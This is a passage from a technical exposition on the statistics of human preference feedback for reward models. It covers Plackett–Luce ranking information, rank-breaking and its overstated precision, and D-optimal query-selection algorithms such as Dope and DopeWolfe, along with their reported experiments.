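where the sum runs over every answer in the set. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. In the running example with θ = (2,2), the model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

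The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of such picks. The person chooses the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on until one remains. The probability of the order A, B, C is the probability of picking A from all three (0.87) times the probability of then picking B over C (0.88), or about 0.76.

Both models can also be described using hidden scores. Each answer's score is its reward plus independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution. The person picks the answer with the highest score or ranks the answers by score. Deleting C from a ranking of A, B and C therefore leaves an ordinary Bradley–Terry comparison of A with B, which matters for rank-breaking below.

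The models assume that the odds of picking A over B do not depend on which other answers are present. This is doubtful when some answers are near copies of each other. If a developer adds a duplicate of B to the set, we expect it to take votes mainly from B, but the models predict that it will take votes from every answer in proportion to that answer's share. The calculations below make the same assumption.

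### The information in each reply

For a best-only reply, the log-likelihood of picking answer i is x_iᵀθ − log Σ_j exp(x_jᵀθ). Its gradient is x_i − x̄, where x̄ = Σ_j p_j x_j is the average feature vector, weighted by the probability of each pick. Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose and averaging over the possible picks gives the covariance matrix of the chosen answer's features. A covariance can always be rewritten in terms of differences, so

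I_best = Σ_{i<j} p_i p_j z_ij z_ijᵀ.

Each pair contributes its zzᵀ with an outcome weight of p_i p_j, which reduces to p(1−p) when there are two answers. The matrix is standard in discrete choice experiments, surveys that ask people to choose among several products or services. Mao, Kessels and van der Zanden (2024), in *Constructing Bayesian Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Experiments by Simulated Annealing*, write it in an equivalent form and use its determinant to choose the sets of options.

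A full ranking contains K − 1 successive picks. Given the earlier picks, the gradient of each new one averages to zero, so the picks add no cross terms and their information matrices simply add up. We do not know in advance which answers will remain at each stage, so we average over the possibilities:

I_rank = Σ_stages E[ Σ_{i<j remaining} p_i p_j z_ij z_ijᵀ ],

with the probabilities recalculated at every stage for the answers still in the set. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, derive the same matrix for the case where every item has its own separate reward.

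### Counting in comparisons when rewards are equal

These matrices are easier to interpret when converted into a number of binary comparisons. Suppose all K answers have the same reward. A natural unit is one comparison between two answers drawn at random from the set. Its outcome weight is 1/4, and there are K(K−1)/2 equally likely pairs, so on average a comparison contributes 1/(2K(K−1)) times the sum of zzᵀ over all pairs.

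In a best-only reply, every p_i is 1/K, so every pair has weight 1/K². Dividing by the average for a random comparison gives

value of a best-only reply = 2(K−1)/K.

Choosing the best of three answers gives as much information as 1.33 binary comparisons, and choosing the best of five gives as much as 1.6. The total stays below 2 however many answers are added. More answers create more pairs, but each answer is less likely to win, so each pair contributes less information.

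The value of a full ranking follows directly. When rewards are equal, the answers remaining at each stage are a random subset, so a pick from m remaining answers is worth 2(m−1)/m comparisons. A ranking of five answers is worth 1.6 + 1.5 + 1.33 + 1 = 5.43. In general,

value of a full ranking = 2(K − H_K), with H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

| Answers shown, K | Pairs implied by a ranking | Value of a full ranking | Value of a best-only reply |
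|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.43 | 1.60 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 1.78 |

The number of pairs implied by a ranking of K answers grows with the square of K, but the information in the ranking grows only roughly in proportion to K, because a ranking cannot contain more information than the K hidden, noisy scores that produced it. Hajek and colleagues use this idea to derive a lower limit on the estimation error by imagining an observer who sees all the scores. In their simulations, the error came close to that limit when rankings were long and numerous.

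Two sets of simulations agree with the calculation. Hajek and colleagues generated rankings of 1,024 items and split them into rankings of smaller, non-overlapping groups. Going from the full list to pairs raised the mean squared error by a factor of about 4 when all rewards were equal. The formula also gives 4, since a long ranking of K items is as informative as nearly 2K comparisons and splitting it into separate pairs leaves K/2. When the rewards were spread evenly between −2 and 2, the factor was about 6.

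Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, simulated 5,800 rankings of three to six items from a pool of 200 with similar rewards. The standard deviation of an estimated reward was 0.124 with full rankings and 0.220 when they kept only the top item. The variances differ by a factor of about 3.1, so matching one full ranking would take about 3.1 best-only replies, which agrees with the formulas for that mix of ranking lengths.

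The limited value of best-only replies also fits a theoretical result in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). In best-of-several choices, the number of options changes the error only by a constant factor and does not affect how fast the error falls with more data.

Measuring in random comparisons somewhat overstates the advantage of rankings and best-only replies, because a developer who can choose pairs well would learn more from each comparison. Suppose A, B, C and E, the answer that cites a source but doesn't address the question, all have equal rewards. The D-optimal pairwise design puts half its labels on A against C and half on E against B, because the answers in those pairs differ in both features. Each label is then worth 1.5 random comparisons. A ranking of the four answers is worth 3.83 random comparisons but only 2.56 well-chosen ones, and a best-only reply is worth exactly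 one well-chosen comparison.

### The three answers when preferences are strong

With unequal rewards, a ranking's information matrix is generally no longer a scalar multiple of the matrix for binary comparisons, so the number of comparisons equivalent to one ranking depends on the design criterion. For D-optimality, we can use the number of comparisons, allocated by the best pairwise design, that would give the same determinant. With two features, this number is the square root of the ratio of the ranking's determinant to the determinant of the pairwise design's average information matrix per comparison.

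For A, B and C with θ = (2,2), the best pairwise design splits its labels between AB and BC and has a determinant of 0.00276 per label. The weights for the other two formats are:

| Query | Weight on AB | Weight on BC | Weight on AC | Determinant | Value in comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three | 0.1017 | 0.0019 | 0.0138 | 0.00161 | 0.77 |
| Full ranking | 0.1034 | 0.0929 | 0.0158 | 0.01271 | 2.15 |

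In this example, a best-only reply is less informative than a single binary comparison, even though the person has to consider three answers. This is because people pick A 87% of the time. Those replies show that A is better than the other two, but they contain almost nothing about how B compares with C. The gap between B and C affects a best-only reply only when A loses, so its weight is 0.0019, compared with 0.105 if we asked about B and C directly.

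A full ranking avoids this problem because, once the person has set A aside, the next pick directly compares B with C. Most of the time, the ranking therefore works like the two queries in the best pairwise design, A against B and B against C.

The best-only reply gives a variance of 9.7 for the gap between A and B, compared with 19.0 for one label under the pairwise design. For the gap between B and C, its variance is 71.5, compared with 19.0. A developer who wants to know how far the best answer is ahead of the runner-up might still reasonably prefer it, although its high variance for the other gap worsens its score on the determinant criterion.

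The effect grows as the rewards move further apart. In the next table, both weights in θ equal t, and the value is again relative to the best pairwise design for that t.

| t | Probability of picking A | Value of a full ranking | Value of a best-only reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.40 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 2.15 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.05 | 0.46 |

The value of the ranking stays above 2, while the value of the best-only reply falls towards zero. Best-only questions therefore need to be selected much more carefully. They work best when no answer is a clear favourite, and a developer needs some prior estimate of the rewards to judge that.

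### Rank-breaking

Many developers split each ranking into all its pairwise comparisons and fit the Bradley–Terry model as if the comparisons were independent, rather than fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the rankings. This is called rank-breaking. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that OpenAI used it to train the reward model for InstructGPT, an early language model tuned on human feedback.

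The comparisons within a ranking are not independent. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C, so the third comparison adds no information. Two comparisons that share an answer are related even when they don't determine a third. When rewards are equal, the probability that A ranks above both B and C is 1/3, whereas two independent coin flips would give 1/4, because an answer that happens to receive a high score tends to do well in all its comparisons.

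For complete rankings, this dependence does not bias the estimate in large samples. Deleting the other answers from a Plackett–Luce ranking leaves an ordinary comparison, so each pair, taken alone, follows the Bradley–Terry model with the true θ. The gradient of the rank-breaking likelihood therefore averages to zero at the true θ, since dependence between the terms of a sum does not change its average. Han and Xu show that when each item has its own reward, the estimated rewards make each item's expected rank match its observed average rank.

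Incomplete rankings are riskier. Suppose people name only the worst of A, B and C, and a developer records that the other two each beat it. With θ = (2,2) and replies drawn from Plackett–Luce rankings, the estimated gap between A and B converges to about 3.4 instead of the true 2, so more data would not correct the error. The selected pairs no longer follow the Bradley–Terry model because the developer records a comparison of A with B only when one of them comes last.

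Building on earlier work, *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) explains which comparisons are safe to use. The reply must identify an item and everything ranked below it. The developer can then compare that item with each of those below it, giving these comparisons equal weight. A best-only reply meets this condition because the chosen answer beat all the others, but a worst-only reply does not.

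### What rank-breaking does to the stated precision

Even with complete rankings, the usual standard errors are wrong, because software that treats the pairs as independent counts a ranking of K answers as K(K−1)/2 separate comparisons. When rewards are equal, we can calculate the error from the number of other answers that a given answer beats. If its K − 1 comparisons were independent, this number would have variance (K−1)/4. In a ranking, every position is equally likely, so the variance is (K²−1)/12, which is (K+1)/3 times as large.

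The reported standard errors are therefore too small by a factor of √((K+1)/3), where K is the number of answers ranked. For five answers the factor is 1.41, and a nominal 95% confidence interval would contain the true value about 83% of the time. For nine answers, coverage drops to about 72%.

The covariance of the estimate from n rankings is approximately H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n, where H is the information per ranking under the independent-pairs model and J is the actual covariance of the gradient from one ranking. H and J would be equal if the pairs were independent. With the corresponding correction, nominal 95% intervals in Han and Xu's simulations had coverage very close to 95%.

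The same calculation gives the true value of a ranking after rank-breaking. Dividing the K(K−1)/2 claimed comparisons by (K+1)/3 gives 3K(K−1)/(2(K+1)).

| Answers ranked, K | Comparisons claimed | Value with rank-breaking | Value with the full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.00 | 5.43 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.80 | 12.34 |

Rank-breaking loses about 8% of the information in a ranking of five answers and 12% in a ranking of nine. For very long rankings, the loss approaches a quarter. In the three-answer example with θ = (2,2), rank-breaking appears to provide as much information as 2.31 comparisons but actually provides as much as 2.06, while the full likelihood provides as much as 2.15. Overconfidence is a more serious problem than lost information at these lengths, especially if the developer uses the standard errors to decide when to stop collecting data.

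Hajek and colleagues also study splitting each ranking into pairs that share no items, which avoids the dependence. Ordinary standard errors are then correct, but a ranking of four answers yields only two comparisons when it is worth 3.83. This seems a large loss of information when one could correct the standard errors instead.

### What Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved

In the setting closest to reward modelling, Zhu and colleagues compare an estimator that maximises the full Plackett–Luce likelihood with one that uses rank-breaking. They assume that reward is linear in fixed features and that people rank K answers to each prompt according to the Plackett–Luce model.

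They prove that both converge to the true θ in the directions that the data cover, with an error that shrinks at a rate of √(d/n) for n rankings. Their bound for the full-likelihood estimator also grows with K, which they attribute to a loose proof. A second theorem concerns large samples, where both estimators are approximately normal. The full-likelihood estimator then has the inverse of the Fisher information as its covariance, while rank-breaking has a covariance of the H⁻¹JH⁻¹ form. The full likelihood is therefore at least as precise in every direction. (Anyone using their printed formula for the Fisher information should halve it, because it counts each pair twice. The version in Hajek and colleagues has the necessary factor of ½.)

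The theorem does not give the size of the advantage, but the table above suggests it is small for short rankings. In Han and Xu's simulation, rank-breaking raised the standard deviation from 0.124 to 0.131, so a developer would need about 12% more rankings to compensate. Zhu and colleagues simulated up to 500 rankings with three random features. The full likelihood had a smaller error than rank-breaking at both K = 4 and K = 9, and the gap was larger at K = 9, as the calculation predicts.

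Rank-breaking still has the practical advantage of requiring less computation. The expected information in a full ranking is an average over every possible order, and the number of orders grows as K factorial. With 200 items, Han and Xu needed 48 seconds to compute standard deviations for the full likelihood, but less than one second for rank-breaking. For a dataset of horse races with up to 14 runners, they used only rank-breaking because the full calculation required too much computation.

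Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, even found that rank-breaking performed better than the full likelihood in their algorithm for choosing sets of answers. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the estimator. Their algorithm updates its estimate after each ranking instead of refitting to all the data, and it selects different sets under the two methods.

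The double counting affects the choice of queries most when rankings differ in length. If every ranking has K answers and rewards are equal, counting pairs overstates the information by a constant factor, so the design is the same. The matrix used by Dope, which sums zzᵀ over all pairs in a list, is also proportional to the true information in this case. But if a developer can choose between lists of three and nine, counting pairs makes a ranking of nine look 12 times as informative as a ranking of three, while the true ratio under equal rewards is about 5.3.

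## How does determinant-based selection work for ranked lists?

When people rank whole lists, the developer has to choose which lists to show them. Dope, the algorithm by Mukherjee and colleagues, chooses them using the unweighted determinant rule and treats each list as a set of pairwise comparisons.

### The steps of Dope

Dope starts with L prompts, each with a fixed list of K answers, and a budget of n rankings. The goal is to order the answers correctly in all L lists, including those that nobody ranks.

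1. For each list i, calculate the feature difference z for every pair of answers. Put these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix A_i, which has d rows and K(K−1)/2 columns.
2. For a design that gives list i a share w_i of the budget, form the design matrix M(w) = Σ w_i A_i A_iᵀ. Here A_i A_iᵀ is the sum of zzᵀ over all pairs in the list.
3. Find the shares that maximise log det M(w).
4. Draw n lists at random with probabilities w_i, and ask a person to rank each one.
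5. Estimate θ by maximum likelihood under the Plackett–Luce model, and sort every list by estimated reward.

The replies are not used until step 5, so all the lists can be sent out together. Step 3 is a concave problem that standard software can solve. Solving it took about 5 seconds for 100 lists and 50 seconds for 800. Because step 5 uses the full Plackett–Luce likelihood, Dope avoids the overconfident standard errors of rank-breaking.

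The main difference from pairwise design is that the developer cannot choose the comparisons in a list separately. Suppose people rank three answers at a time from the running example. A cites a source and addresses the question, B only addresses the question, E only cites a source, and C does neither. For all four possible lists, the matrix A_i A_iᵀ has 2s on the diagonal. The off-diagonal entries are 1 for ABC and ACE, and −1 for ABE and BCE.

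If every person ranks ABC, the determinant of M is 3. If half of them rank ABE instead, the off-diagonal entries cancel and the determinant rises to 4. ABC includes the pair A and C, which provides information about θ₁ + θ₂, while ABE includes B and E, which provides information about θ₁ − θ₂.

### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem for lists

Mukherjee and colleagues extend the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem from single vectors to matrices. If the columns of the A_i together span all d dimensions, three statements about a design w are equivalent:

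- w maximises det M(w).
- w minimises the largest value of tr(A_iᵀM⁻¹A_i) over the lists.
- The largest value of tr(A_iᵀM⁻¹A_i) is exactly d.

The trace is the sum of zᵀM⁻¹z over the pairs in a list, which would be the total prediction variance for that list if replies were numerical. It is also the derivative of log det M with respect to w_i. Its average over the lists, weighted by their shares, is tr(M⁻¹M) = d, so the earlier proof still works with the trace in place of the single variance.

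In the example, the design that splits the budget between ABC and ABE has M equal to twice the identity matrix. Every list then has a trace of 4/2 = 2, which equals d, so no other division of the budget gives a larger determinant. For the design that uses only ABC, the trace for ABE is 10/3, which exceeds d, so shifting some of the budget to ABE would increase the determinant.

The theorem also guarantees an optimal design with at most d(d+1)/2 different lists, regardless of how many lists are available or how long they are. This is because a symmetric d × d matrix has only d(d+1)/2 free entries. If an optimal design uses more lists than that, their matrices A_i A_iᵀ must be linearly dependent, so we can raise some shares and lower others without changing M. We continue until one share reaches zero, drop that list, and repeat. The shares still sum to one because every list used by an optimal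 design has a trace of exactly d.

Because of this limit, rounding every share up to a whole number of rankings adds at most d(d+1)/2 rankings to the budget. The limit helps little when d is large. With 100 features it is 5,050 lists, more than twice the 2,000 in the largest pool that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, and with 4,096 features it is about 8.4 million.

### Dropping the outcome weights

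The matrix M in Dope is not the Fisher information of a ranking. Under the Plackett–Luce model, each zzᵀ has an outcome weight that depends on θ. Mukherjee and colleagues remove this dependence by replacing the weights with a lower bound. They assume that θ and every feature vector have length at most 1, so the exponential of any reward lies between 1/e and e. The information in a ranking is then at least

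e⁻⁴ / (2K(K−1)) × A_i A_iᵀ

in every direction. Since the constant is the same for every list of K answers, it has no effect on which design is best.

The bound is loose. For two answers the constant is about 0.0046, while the smallest outcome weight that the assumptions allow is 0.105. A design that maximises such a loose bound could in principle be poor, so the bound alone is not a strong argument for Dope.

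There is a better argument. When all the answers in a list have equal rewards, a ranking is worth 2(K − H_K) random comparisons, where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, and each of those contributes A_i A_iᵀ/(2K(K−1)) on average. The information in the ranking is therefore exactly c_K A_i A_iᵀ, with

c_K = (K − H_K) / (K(K−1)).

If all lists have the same length, c_K does not affect the comparison between designs, and Dope's design is the locally D-optimal one for equal rewards.

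| Answers in the list, K | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on each pair, c_K | 0.250 | 0.194 | 0.136 | 0.086 |

If lists differ in length, c_K does not drop out, and step 2 should use Σ w_i c_K A_i A_iᵀ, with c_K set by the length of each list. Suppose the pool contains only a ranking of ABC and a binary comparison of E with B. The unweighted rule puts the whole budget on the ranking, while the correct weights for equal rewards give the ranking 82% and the comparison 18%. Omitting c_K loses little here, since the unweighted design still has a D-efficiency of 97.5%, but c_K is known in advance, so there is no reason to leave it out.

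Unequal rewards are a bigger problem. Let θ = (2,2), so that A has a reward of 4, B and E have 2, and C has 0. The best design under the full Plackett–Luce information has everyone rank ABE. People usually put A first and then choose between B and E, which are equally good but differ in both features. Dope's design, which splits the rankings equally between ABC and ABE, has a D-efficiency of about 84%, so it needs 19% more rankings for the same precision.

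### Did the weights help in practice?

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether estimated weights would improve on Dope. They simulated binary comparisons with 36 features and a budget of 500 labels. The "plug-in" designs in the table use Dope for the first 100 to 400 labels, estimate θ once, and collect the remaining labels with a D-optimal design for that estimate. The last row uses the true θ, which a developer would not have. The prediction error is the largest squared error in any reward difference, and the ranking loss is the average number of wrongly ordered pairs per list.

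| Design | Largest prediction error | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dope | 15.8 | 0.107 |
| Plug-in after 100 labels | 100.4 | 0.142 |
| Plug-in after 200 labels | 65.8 | 0.114 |
| Plug-in after 300 labels | 30.5 | 0.103 |
| Plug-in after 400 labels | 19.8 | 0.104 |
| Weights from the true θ | 9.2 | 0.092 |

No plug-in design had a smaller prediction error than Dope, and the best of them had about the same ranking loss as Dope. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the extra complexity isn't worthwhile. This seems to conflict with tests by Shen and colleagues, in which the weighted rule beat the unweighted one.

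The last row of the table largely explains the difference. With the right weights, the largest error was 42% lower than Dope's, so the weights were useful and the problem was the estimate of θ. A hundred binary replies are very few for 36 unknowns. Logistic regression on so little data tends to exaggerate the size of θ, which makes many replies look more predictable than they are and steers the design away from useful queries. The plug-in designs also never revised their estimate, whereas Shen and colleagues retrained their model after every batch.

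The simulation's settings weaken another possible explanation, that the weights varied too little to matter. Under the assumed bounds on length, p(1−p) can vary only about 2.4-fold, but the simulation did not keep to those bounds. It drew the 36 entries of θ at random between 0 and 1, which gives a vector of length about 3.5 if the draws were uniform. The largest possible reward difference is then around 6, where p(1−p) is only about 0.002.

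Such differences were rare, however. The features were products of random unit vectors, so the reward difference between two answers had a standard deviation of only about 0.8, and most outcome weights were above 0.2. The weights probably mattered for only a minority of lists, but those lists could still have a large effect on a measure that uses only the worst list. The experiment is good evidence against estimating the weights once from very few labels, but not evidence that the weights are unimportant.

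### Experiments with ranked lists

In their main ranking experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues compared Dope with four other methods. One chose lists uniformly at random. Two represented each list by the average of its answers' feature vectors; one of these then computed an optimal design, and the other clustered the lists. The fourth was APO, which they extended to longer lists by splitting each list into pairs.

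Averaging features is a poor way to represent a list. In the running example, the pair A and C has the same average features as the pair B and E, (½, ½), but the two comparisons give information about different combinations of the weights.

Dope had the lowest ranking loss on all three datasets. The last two columns of the table show how many rankings the closest rivals used to reach their lowest loss, and how many Dope used to match it.

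| Dataset | Answers per list | Lists | Features | Closest rivals | Dope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 4 | 400 | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar | 5 | 2,000 | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 2,000 | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

The saving was as large on the Anthropic data, where each list had only two answers, as on Nectar. The gain therefore seems to come from choosing the right prompts rather than from using long lists.

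All the rankings in these experiments were simulated. For Nectar and the Anthropic data, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a Plackett–Luce model to the recorded preferences and then generated new rankings from it. The design therefore assumed exactly the model that produced the rankings, including the features in which reward is linear. They had also reduced the text embeddings from 768 dimensions to 10 or 6 by random projection before combining prompt and answer. A threefold saving is plausible under these conditions, but it would probably be smaller with real annotators.

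They also prove that the largest total squared error in any list shrinks at a rate of d²/n, and that the probability of misordering two answers falls exponentially with n once n is large enough. The exponential rate scales with the square of the reward gap, so halving the gap between two answers means it takes four times as many rankings to order them equally reliably. They acknowledge that their designs may not be optimal for ranking, since the determinant ignores which answers are close in reward.

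### Choosing which answers to rank together

Dope takes the lists as given. But a developer may have 100 answers to one prompt and need to decide which to show together. There are 4,950 possible pairs, 161,700 triples, and about 17 trillion sets of ten. Step 3 of Dope assigns a share to each list, so it cannot handle this many lists.

*Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani et al., 2024) keeps Dope's objective but replaces the solver with DopeWolfe, which applies the Frank–Wolfe method to sets instead of pairs. In each round, DopeWolfe finds the set S with the highest score, tr(A_SᵀM⁻¹A_S), and replaces M with (1−α)M + αA_S A_Sᵀ, choosing the α between 0 and 1 that maximizes the determinant of the new M.

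Each round adds at most one new set to the design, so a design that starts with one set contains at most 1,001 sets after 1,000 rounds. Only those sets need to be stored. Scoring is the difficult part because, in its basic form, it covers every possible set in every round.

DopeWolfe instead randomly samples R candidate sets in each round and chooses the best one. With R = 100,000, the chosen set is on average in the top 0.001% of all sets, so it is usually a good choice, though almost never the best.

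DopeWolfe also avoids repeating calculations when it scores sets. A set's score is the sum of zᵀM⁻¹z over its pairs, so the algorithm calculates each of the 4,950 pairs' terms once per round and looks up the 45 it needs for any set of ten. This works only because the rule is unweighted. Under the Plackett–Luce model with unequal rewards, a pair's weight depends on the other answers in the set, so one stored number per pair would not be enough.

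The remaining cost is in updating M⁻¹ and finding α. Since A_S has r = K(K−1)/2 columns, the determinant after a step follows from a smaller r × r matrix:

log det M_new − log det M = d log(1−α) + log det(I + (α/(1−α)) A_SᵀM⁻¹A_S).

A similar identity updates the inverse. These formulas save a lot of computation when r is much smaller than d. They save less for sets of ten, where r is 45, because the experiments with sets that large had only 78 or 98 features. The same update could use only ten columns, because the sum of zzᵀ over all pairs equals K times the sum of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ over the answers, where x̄ is their average.

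Thekumparampil and colleagues prove that DopeWolfe converges to the optimal design. For a fixed number of features, the expected number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best log determinant is of order

(number of possible sets / R) × (1/ε).

The proof relies only on progress made in rounds where the sample contains the best set. With sets of ten from 100 answers and R = 100,000, that happens about once in 173 million rounds. The actual runs settled after about 200 rounds on one dataset and 1,500 on another, so the guarantee has little bearing on them.

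The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem for lists suggests a more useful check. Because log det M is concave, a design's log determinant is below the optimum by at most the highest set score minus d. Scoring all 17 trillion sets is infeasible, but a set of ten contains 45 pairs, so its score is at most 45 times the largest stored pair value. The resulting bound may be too loose to prove that a design is nearly optimal, but it takes almost no computation.

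#### Measured results

Thekumparampil and colleagues ran simulations on pairs and triples from Nectar and two search datasets, BEIR-COVID and TREC-DL. DopeWolfe produced a lower ranking loss than both random selection and DBSCAN, a clustering method, on all three datasets for budgets from 100 to 1,000 rankings. It also beat a second clustering method on the two search datasets, but that method ran out of memory on Nectar. The paper shows the losses only as curves. For BEIR-COVID triples, 1,000 rounds of DopeWolfe took 1,647 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, and about 100 rounds were usually enough.

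The two search datasets were easier than their 100 features make them look. Each test used one question with 100 answers, and each feature was the product of one of ten question features and one of ten answer features. With the question fixed, the feature differences between answers can vary in only ten directions, so the model in effect had ten weights to learn.

Another experiment used the actual rankings in the search datasets instead of simulated ones. DopeWolfe beat random selection at every list length, and both methods improved as the lists grew longer. Because the recorded rankings never change, querying a set twice would return the same ranking. Thekumparampil and colleagues therefore used only the sets with the largest shares, 25 for BEIR-COVID and 500 for TREC-DL. This departs from the theory, in which shares determine how often to repeat a query. The models had 98 and 78 features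 for 100 answers, so they could give nearly every answer its own reward. A good design therefore mainly had to choose sets that together covered all the answers.

These results support DopeWolfe as a way to search a very large pool. They don't test the choice of objective, because none of the compared methods used outcome weights.

### Picking the best of four images

The same approach works when people name only the best item in a set. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) uses it to learn one user's taste in images. The system builds four prompts for an image generator in parallel over six steps. Each step adds a word or phrase to every prompt, such as a subject, a style or a type of lighting. The user then picks the best of the four resulting images, so one episode yields six replies.

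Schacht and colleagues assume a multinomial logit model in which reward is linear in an embedding of the partial prompt. Because θ is unknown, they set every choice probability to 1/K, so the information in a reply is again the unweighted matrix, multiplied by 1/K². They justify this by averaging over a symmetric prior for θ, and state that the result is exact for two items. The probability p of choosing a given item does average one half, but the information depends on p(1−p). If the reward difference is equally likely to be 2 or −2, p(1−p) is 0.105 in both cases, well below the 1/4 that the approximation uses. The approximation therefore still overvalues comparisons between very different items.

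#### Designing the prompt generators

There are too many possible prompts to assign a share to every set of four, so Schacht and colleagues instead design four policies, which are rules for choosing the next phrase at random. They optimise how often each policy uses each phrase at each step. Frank–Wolfe suits this problem because finding the best direction for each update is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the slope of the objective as the reward. For a vocabulary of about 5,000 phrases, the whole optimisation took around ten minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

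Schacht and colleagues' formula for the expected information depends only on the average of the four policies' phrase frequencies, so it does not account for whether the images in a set will differ. With two policies and two images, for example, every reply is informative if one policy always shows the first image and the other always shows the second. If both policies instead choose an image at random, half the questions compare an image with itself and provide no information, yet the formula gives both designs the same value. Schacht and colleagues prove that Frank–Wolfe finds the global optimum of their objective, but because of this error the optimum may not be the most informative design.

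The paper also describes a version that avoids the problem by scoring the actual sets of prompts that the policies produce. Each policy in this version is a small language model trained to increase the log determinant. After 200 training steps, the four models produced clearly different kinds of prompts, but the paper does not report whether this improved estimates of a user's taste.

#### Results with a simulated user

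The main experiments used the phrase-based version with V-optimality instead of the determinant. V-optimality minimises the total variance of a chosen group of reward differences, so it suits a developer who knows in advance which predictions matter. Schacht and colleagues chose the differences between phrases of the same category. With simulated users whose θ was known, the method recovered θ more accurately than random prompts did.

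They then used GPT-4.1-mini in place of a human user and asked it to choose images in ten styles. After 50 episodes, or 300 choices, the model trained on designed queries predicted 60.4% of held-out choices, compared with 51.1% for random queries and 25% for guessing. The results varied widely by style. Designed queries did 28 points better for cyberpunk images but 23 points worse for forests, and they did worse in three of the ten styles. The standard error of the average gain, calculated from the ten differences, is about 5 points, so the 9-point gain could easily be partly luck.

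The comparison is also limited because each method was tested on held-out choices from episodes that the same method had generated. If designed queries show images that are easier to tell apart, the user's choices may also be easier to predict, and accuracy would rise even if the estimate of θ were no better. Testing both models on one shared set of questions would have separated these effects.

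## What changes when people give ratings, ties or degrees of preference?

Rankings and best-of-several choices record only the order of the answers. Ratings and degrees of preference also record how far apart the answers are, so a comparison can be worth asking about even when the winner is obvious.

### Rating answers one at a time

In the simplest case, a person gives every answer in a list a number. Mukherjee and colleagues cover this with a second version of Dope, modelled on the way annotators grade search results for relevance. It assumes that each rating equals the answer's reward plus noise, y = xᵀθ + ε. The matrix A_i for a list now holds the answers' own features instead of their differences, and ordinary least squares replaces the Plackett–Luce likelihood:

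θ̂ = (Σ xxᵀ)⁻¹ Σ xy,

where the sums run over every rated answer. Substituting xᵀθ + ε for y gives an error of (Σ xxᵀ)⁻¹ Σ xε. The true θ has cancelled, so, as with numerical comparisons, a developer can compute the optimal design in advance, without the approximation that the ranking version needs.

The matrix form of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem implies that, if the noise has variance 1, the total prediction variance in any list is at most d/n after n lists. Mukherjee and colleagues use this to prove that, with ratings, the largest total squared error in any list is of order (d² + d log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ. Their bound for rankings is larger by a factor of K⁶, but this is not evidence that ratings are that much better, because a factor of K⁴ comes from an inequality by Zhu and colleagues that may be loose. Mukherjee and colleagues also bound the probability of misordering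 two answers by 2exp(−Δ²n/(8d)), where Δ is the reward gap. With d = 36 features and a gap of half a standard deviation of the noise, this bound falls to 5% only after about 4,250 lists.

The experiment used 400 questions with four answers each, 36 features, and ratings simulated from the same linear model. Dope's ranking loss fell fastest, but uniform sampling, APO and the design based on average features were close behind. The features were products of random vectors, so randomly chosen lists probably covered all directions in feature space fairly well.

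The model also assumes that everyone's scale has the same zero. In the running example, A has both features, B and E have one each, and C has neither. If people rate three answers at a time and share a zero, the D-optimal design has everyone rate A, B and E. If each person has their own zero, so that a harsh grader takes the same amount off every answer, only differences within a list are informative. The information in a list of K ratings is then the matrix that Dope uses for rankings, divided by K, and the best design is again to show half the people A, B and C and the other half A, B and E. When all lists have the same length, the unweighted determinant rule is therefore exactly right for these ratings.

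Real rating scales are coarser than this. On a scale from 1 to 5, almost everyone will give an excellent answer a 5, so their ratings won't show whether it is slightly or far above the threshold for a 5. Describing such ratings requires a model for ordered categories, which also covers comparisons with replies such as "slightly better" and "much better".

### The cumulative logit model

Suppose a person comparing two answers perceives the reward difference u = zᵀθ plus some random noise, and then reports which band the result falls into. Thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < … < ζ_{J−1} separate the J possible replies, which run from "much worse" to "much better". If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the probability of reply k or any lower reply is

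F_k = σ(ζ_k − u),

and the probability of reply k itself is p_k = F_k − F_{k−1}, with F₀ = 0 and F_J = 1. This is the cumulative logit model. With a single threshold at zero it is the Bradley–Terry model. For ratings of single answers, u is the reward xᵀθ instead of a difference.

The outcome weight follows from the same steps as before. The gradient of log p_k with respect to θ is z multiplied by (dp_k/du)/p_k. Multiplying this vector by its own transpose and averaging over the replies gives zzᵀ times

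outcome weight = Σ_k (dp_k/du)² / p_k.

Yang, Tong and Mandal (2015), in *D-optimal Designs with Ordered Categorical Data*, derive this weight for a general class of noise distributions. For logistic noise, dp_k/du equals −p_k(1 − F_k − F_{k−1}), and some algebra reduces the weight to

outcome weight = (1 − Σ_k p_k³) / 3.

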